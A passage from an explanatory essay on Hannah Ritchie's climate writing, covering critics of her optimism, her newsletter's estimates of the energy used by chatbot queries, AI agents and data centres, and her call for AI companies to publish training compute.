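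The bigger worry is whether mines can open in time. *A mining reality check on net zero* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) agrees that the resources exist but projects a massive shortfall of lithium and copper for reaching net zero by 2050, because some mines take decades to open. Ritchie had already named mine construction and geopolitics as larger obstacles than reserves. In a later interview with Then Do Better she was more relaxed, and expected exploration, efficiency and substitution to keep supplies stable. The number of mines that open in the next ten years will be much better evidence for judging between these views than the size of the reserves.

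### Reception, and the question of power

Favourable reviewers mostly praise her clarity. John Kroencke, in CEME's *‘Not the End of the World’ by Hannah Ritchie*, thinks she deftly clears up confusion about environmental issues. Bill Gates calls *Clearing the Air* one of the clearest explanations of the climate challenge he has read, and the publisher, Penguin Random House, quotes the *Guardian*'s reviewer as finding it "refreshingly pragmatic and undoomy".

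The critics focus more on what the books leave out. Draper and colleagues welcome Ritchie's attention to which actions work and accept that many routes to sustainability are technically feasible. But they find no explanation of how citizens can press governments for measures such as a carbon tax, which is her main recommendation, or of how to make oil companies stop selling oil. Donald makes a similar complaint for Mongabay about a book that Ritchie wanted to be "apolitical". Sublation Magazine groups her with the journalist Akshat Rathi as "techno-optimists and political-pessimists" who offer new machines instead of social change.

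Ritchie has answered parts of this criticism. She told Living on Earth that fossil fuel businesses have an incentive to sow doubt, although she thinks half-truths do more harm than outright lies. She complained to Then Do Better that permits and grid connections hold up renewable projects that are ready to go. She often cites the ozone layer, acid rain and Norway's electric cars as evidence that governments can move fast when they want to.

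None of this explains what to do about people who profit from delay. Sean Illing, who interviewed Ritchie for The Gray Area, sums up her view as saying that belief is now more of a bottleneck than technology. Yet she also says that most people in every country surveyed already want climate action, and that clean technology is often the cheaper choice. If so, something besides opinion and price must be slowing things down. Permits are part of it, and the vested interests her critics point to are probably another part. Data can show who emits most and how long projects wait for a connection. Ritchie says little about who ought to pay, which data can't settle.

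She is also reluctant to assign blame. In the first book she urges environmentalists to treat each other as teammates if they want roughly the same things. Draper and colleagues reply that responsibility means very little if nobody is to blame for ignoring it.

They also doubt that optimism makes people act, and fear that it could make people complacent. Ritchie's target is narrower than they suggest. By "doomer" she means someone who says it is too late to do anything, and she accepts that climate change could be catastrophic. She thinks the doomer message leads to inaction and harms young people's mental health, and that missed doomsday deadlines make scientists look foolish. To counter complacency, she likes Max Roser's diagram of three overlapping statements: the world is awful, it is much better than it was, and it can be much better still. But her evidence that despair stops people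 acting is mostly letters from young readers and conversations with climate scientists. Experiments could test this, but neither she nor the philosophers offer any.

### "Solvable" is not a forecast

Ritchie claims that people can solve these problems if they do the right things. She told 80,000 Hours that she isn't offering a "wishy-washy 'It'll all be fine'". Her claim is useful against despair but hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on people who didn't act.

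Ritchie told RNZ she was cautiously optimistic that this generation will leave the environment better than it found it. In the later Then Do Better interview, she thought the energy transition would probably be fast enough to limit warming to about 2°C. She estimates that current policies would lead to 2.5 to 3°C, so she is expecting governments and markets to do much more than they do now.

Ritchie is most pessimistic about biodiversity. Species are going extinct faster than in any of the five previous mass extinctions. A mass extinction means losing about 75 percent of species within roughly two million years, so the present rate would have to continue for a very long time to cause one. Ritchie has "some faith" that people will stop the losses before then. Her best evidence is that conservation and reintroduction have brought several European mammals back from very low numbers.

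## The newsletter and its estimates of AI's energy use

Ritchie launched her newsletter in 2022 as "Sustainability – without the hot air", after MacKay's book. By 5 December she had renamed it Sustainability by numbers because of trademark concerns. In her launch post, she described it as a personal project where she could share stronger opinions and more "half-baked" sums than on Our World in Data.

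Ritchie reports in *Under-the-hood of writing on Substack* that her newsletter, Sustainability by Numbers, had a little over 56,000 subscribers in June 2025. About half of them opened any given email, and each article got 50,000 to 120,000 reads because many readers don't subscribe. Ritchie, who loves S-curves, was annoyed that her own growth chart was a straight line. By December 2025 the newsletter had more than 67,000 subscribers, which means it had gained roughly 1,800 a month both before and after June.

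Readers had pledged about $30,000 a year by June 2025, but Ritchie has never switched payments on. She already has a salary, doesn't want to shut out people who can't pay, and thinks charging readers would make her feel she had to publish every week. She keeps the newsletter separate from her job because some of her rougher calculations wouldn't meet Our World in Data's standards. She also sometimes wants to join a current argument, and the site avoids topics that will be out of date in a week.

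In 2026 Ritchie renamed the newsletter "By the Numbers" and widened it to include population, global health and technology. She expected to lose quite a few subscribers who had signed up to read about the environment.

### Three watt-hours

AI was the topic readers asked for most, but Ritchie avoided it for about a year because companies published so little about their energy use. She wrote about it in late 2024 in *What’s the impact of artificial intelligence on energy demand?*, using projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA). She read them as the agency's diplomatic way of telling everyone to "chill out a bit". The IEA expected the world's annual electricity demand to grow by more than 6,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) between 2023 and 2030, with data centres adding only 223 TWh of that. Demand had also grown slowly in the past. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in data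 centres grew more than sixfold, but their electricity use rose by only 6 percent because chips became so much more efficient.

Ritchie warned that the IEA had been very wrong about solar power and electric cars, and might be wrong again. In its 2026 report, the IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. That is twice the increase it forecast in 2024, over a shorter period.

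In May 2025 Ritchie, in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, turned from the world total to the individual user. Many climate-conscious people felt guilty about using chatbots, and for a while she did too. She normally works out all the numbers herself, but this time she took the main one from Andy Masley, a fellow Substack writer who used to teach physics, after checking his assumptions. The calculation is short:

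1. One ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity. A watt-hour is what a one-watt device uses in an hour.
2. Britain generates about 4,500 kilowatt-hours per person per year, or roughly 12,000 Wh a day.
3. Ten queries a day use 30 Wh, about 0.2 percent of that.
4. At 3 grams of carbon dioxide each, ten queries a day come to 11 kilograms a year, against about 7 tonnes for the average Briton.

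The 12,000 Wh figure includes electricity used by shops, offices and factories, so the share of a household's own electricity would be larger. It would still be small, and Ritchie told people to stop worrying.

The 3 Wh figure had weak support. It came from a rule of thumb that a chatbot query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. Ritchie had noted in her first AI post that the multiplier came from a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company in February 2023. The research group Epoch AI had since estimated 0.3 Wh per query. Ritchie said she would bet that the true figure was closer to 0.3 than to 3, and called it crazy that outsiders had to argue about a factor of ten when the companies knew the answer.

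A tenfold error does little harm to this calculation, because the answer is small even with the high figure, and correcting the probable error would make it smaller. This is the proper use of an order-of-magnitude estimate, a rough calculation meant to show whether a quantity is nearer 1, 10 or 100. It also helps that Ritchie published the doubt along with the number, because readers may trust her more than the number deserves. When the blogger Simon Willison (2025) linked to her post in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, he wrote that she had "a lot more credibility in this area" than Masley or himself, although the number came from Masley.

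### Google's figure

Three months later, Google published a detailed estimate for its chatbot, Gemini, and Ritchie (2025) revised her calculations in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* The median text query used 0.24 Wh, about as much as a microwave uses in one second. If that figure is rounded to 0.3 Wh, ten queries a day come to about 0.03 percent of a Briton's electricity use.

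Google also reported that the same query had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, or about 8 Wh (Ritchie writes 9). The old 3 Wh estimate may therefore have been reasonable for 2024 but out of date by the time she used it.

Two other figures were close to Google's 0.24 Wh. Epoch AI had estimated 0.3 Wh, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given 0.34 Wh in a blog post without explaining where it came from. Ritchie suspected that he might have relied on Epoch AI's estimate. If so, the three figures include only two independent estimates. She kept a range of 0.3 to 3 Wh for a typical query rather than applying Google's figure to every chatbot.

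Google left out the energy used to train the model and to run the user's internet connection and device. Its carbon figure is 0.03 grams per query, about a hundredth of what Ritchie had used in May, partly because Google counts clean electricity it has contracted to buy, whether or not that electricity reaches its data centres. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, now also assumes 0.3 Wh, but he adds training, the manufacture of the chips, the time they sit idle and a dirtier-than-average grid. He gets 0.28 grams, nine times Google's figure, but ten queries a day would still come to only about a kilogram a year.

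Google's median of 0.24 Wh describes an ordinary query well, but multiplying it by the number of queries would not give the company's electricity use, another limitation that matters more for the industry than for the user. Suppose 95 queries out of 100 use 0.24 Wh each and the other five use 50 Wh each. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is about 2.7 Wh, eleven times as much. Ritchie asked Google about long research queries and learned that it had no separate figure for them.

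### Requests to agents

Since then, the kinds of requests people make have changed more than the energy used per query. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but new uses such as video and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. An agent is an AI tool that plans a task and carries it out in several steps, often by writing and running code.

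In July 2026 Ritchie brought the estimates together in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). She estimates that a request to an agent uses about 50 Wh when the model reasons, which means working through a problem at length before answering. The average person in the European Union uses about 17,000 Wh of electricity a day, again counting industry and services. Ritchie didn't calculate the last column of this table, which multiplies each figure by ten and divides it by 17,000.

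| Type of request | Wh each | Ten a day, as share of EU electricity use per person |
|---|---|---|
| Typical text query | 0.3 | 0.02% |
| Agent without reasoning, chips only | 1.1 | 0.06% |
| Query with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 | 0.15% |
| Query with 75,000 words of input | 40 | 2.4% |
| Agent with reasoning, chips only | 50 | 2.9% |
| Agent with reasoning, whole data centre | up to 100 | up to 5.9% |

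Ten agent requests a day account for about 3 percent of a European's electricity use, more than 150 times as much as ten simple questions.

The last row comes from the newsletter. The 50 Wh figure covers only the graphics processors that run the model, which may account for as little as half of a data centre's electricity. Ritchie (2026) doubled the figure to allow for this in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, published in May. She left it at 50 Wh in the July article, so the newsletter's estimate is the fuller one. She also calculated that a heavy user making 24 such requests in a working day would use 2,400 Wh. That is about one cycle of a tumble dryer, or 7 percent of the average American's electricity, which she described as "not nothing either".

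The figures for agents are weaker than those for text because they come from benchmark tests, with no company measurements to check them against. They will also soon be out of date if efficiency keeps improving as fast as the IEA describes. Still, they limit how widely her May 2025 advice applies, since she addressed it to people typing questions into a chatbot. Someone who leaves agents running all day has a footprint worth knowing about, though a car or a gas boiler probably matters far more. She had already made an exception for people who generate a lot of video, since one estimate is that five seconds of video uses nearly 1,000 Wh.

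### Where the electricity goes

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Centres that mainly run AI used about 155 TWh of this, or 0.5 percent of the world's electricity. The Energy Institute's figure for all data centres is 788 TWh. Ritchie attributes almost two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which only the Energy Institute includes. The remaining gap is 100 to 150 TWh, which at the upper end is nearly as much as the IEA's estimate for AI.

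Chatbot questions account for very little of the 155 TWh. If people asked 10 billion questions a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, the questions would use 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2 percent. Ritchie calls the other 98 percent the "missing" energy. She doesn't doubt the total, which the IEA estimates from server shipments and the power the servers draw, but it is unclear what the servers are doing.

Training explains some of the gap, though even some of the largest models reportedly took less than 1 TWh each to train. Agents can't explain it alone either, since at 100 Wh per request they would have to handle about 4 billion requests a day. Ritchie thinks the most likely explanation is the AI that people use without choosing to, in search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation. She may be right about feeds and advertising, but search summaries can't be a large part, because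 the IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year.

Most of the arguments against Ritchie's estimates accept her arithmetic. One reader replied to the May 2025 post that one person's clothes don't do much harm either, but fast fashion as a whole does. Masley's answer is that small things add up in absolute terms but don't become a larger share of the total. If chatbots are a 100,000th of each person's emissions, they are about a 100,000th of everyone's. This reasoning works for chatbot questions but not for AI as a whole, because most of AI's electricity goes to things that users don't count as queries.

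Readers of the August post also raised the rebound effect, in which people use so much more of something once it gets cheaper that total energy use rises. The IEA's figures for 2025 support them. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent while the energy per task fell at least tenfold. If that fall applied to everything those centres do, the amount of work must have grown about fifteenfold. The fall in energy use per query that Ritchie described is therefore no reassurance about total energy use.

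Other critics object to calculating personal footprints at all, arguing that it turns a question about companies, power stations and regulation into one about a consumer's conscience, and so distracts from the industry's growth. Ritchie accepts much of this. In the May 2025 post she wrote that AI's total energy demand is a problem, even if it is only about as large as that of other sectors that need electricity, such as cars or heating. Her estimates also support the critics' argument, because if giving up chatbots saves almost nothing, people who want to make a difference have to do something else. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, likewise sees little environmental reason to discourage people from using ChatGPT.

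Data centres' electricity demand is hardest to manage locally. They use 5 percent of electricity in the United States, more than 20 percent in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. Ritchie points out that grids would also struggle if a handful of places had to power all the world's kettles. A data centre is much quicker to build than a power station or a new grid connection. The Bennett School gives the example of the ammunition maker Nammo, which couldn't expand a Norwegian factory to meet Ukraine's needs because a data centre serving TikTok had taken the region's spare electricity.

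According to the IEA, new demand from data centres can raise local electricity prices where supply is tight and lower them where there is electricity to spare, because more customers share the fixed costs. For the climate, Ritchie thinks the source of the electricity arguably matters more than the amount. She is confident that data centres will remain a small share of world demand in the coming years. That prediction is fairly safe until 2030, since the IEA's four scenarios are all within about 100 TWh of its main one, largely because chips and grid connections are scarce. The scenarios diverge after that, and the IEA's doubling of its projection is a good reason not to rely on any of them.

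### The call to publish training compute

Ritchie had asked for better data on AI in nearly every post. On 7 December 2026 she made a more specific request. Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler (2026) argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that AI companies should have to publish the training compute of their models, which is the number of calculations a computer performs to train a model. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently called for openness. Ritchie (2026) adds in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies already need these figures for regulators and could release them the same day.

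Models improve because companies train them with more compute and researchers find better methods, which the article calls "know-how". Suppose a new model is as good as the old one would have been with 100 times the training compute. If the company used 50 times as much, better methods contributed a factor of 2. If it used only twice as much, they contributed a factor of 50.

If compute has driven most of AI's progress, physical limits could eventually slow it down. More compute requires chips from a very small number of factories, new data centres and a lot of electricity. This infrastructure takes years to build, and governments or neighbours can block it. Better methods don't face these limits, so progress that depends on them could continue very fast and leave governments little time to react. Ritchie and her co-authors compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when better machines kept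 growth going long after longer working hours would have stopped adding to it.

Outsiders can't tell which case they are in. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how researchers estimate training compute when a company doesn't report it. One method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, typically 30 to 50 percent. For example, OpenAI trained an image model in 2020 using 2,500 chip-days on chips with a top speed of 125 trillion calculations a second. At 30 percent of that speed, the training took about 8 × 10²¹ calculations.

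For recent models, researchers often have to guess most of those inputs. Epoch AI gives its best estimates a margin of error of a factor of 3 in either direction, and its most speculative ones, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, a factor of 31. The true value behind a speculative estimate of 10²⁶ could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. That range is nearly a thousandfold, too wide to tell a factor of 2 from a factor of 50. Half of the models in Our World in Data's chart have no estimate at all, including almost every leading model of the past year.

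Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its test scores, by comparing it with models whose compute is known. It warns researchers not to use those estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the reasoning would be circular. This means some of the existing estimates can't be used to answer Ritchie's question.

A commenter on her newsletter objected that companies count calculations in different ways. They do, and a common rule would help, but a twofold or threefold disagreement would still be a big improvement on a 31-fold one.

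The companies' better argument is competition. Three days before the article appeared, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, including some that advanced the frontier. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that disclosure put the company at a competitive disadvantage but thought the subject too important for continued secrecy, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said many of the recent gains in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published another figure AI companies rarely share, a record over time of how well the company's models compress text after the first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

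That partly answers Ritchie's question and gives know-how a large role. But it doesn't divide the gains between the two, and the disclosure covers only "most" of the year's models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more compute. A ceiling for unnamed models also can't show how compute grew from one model to the next. The companies would have to publish a figure for each model to show that.

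Those figures would help less with Ritchie's energy estimates. Training Grok 4, a fairly large model from xAI, took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2 percent of AI's electricity in 2025. To explain the missing energy, companies would have to disclose what their chips do the rest of the time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is closer to what she needs, because it includes a snapshot of how the company divides up its compute.
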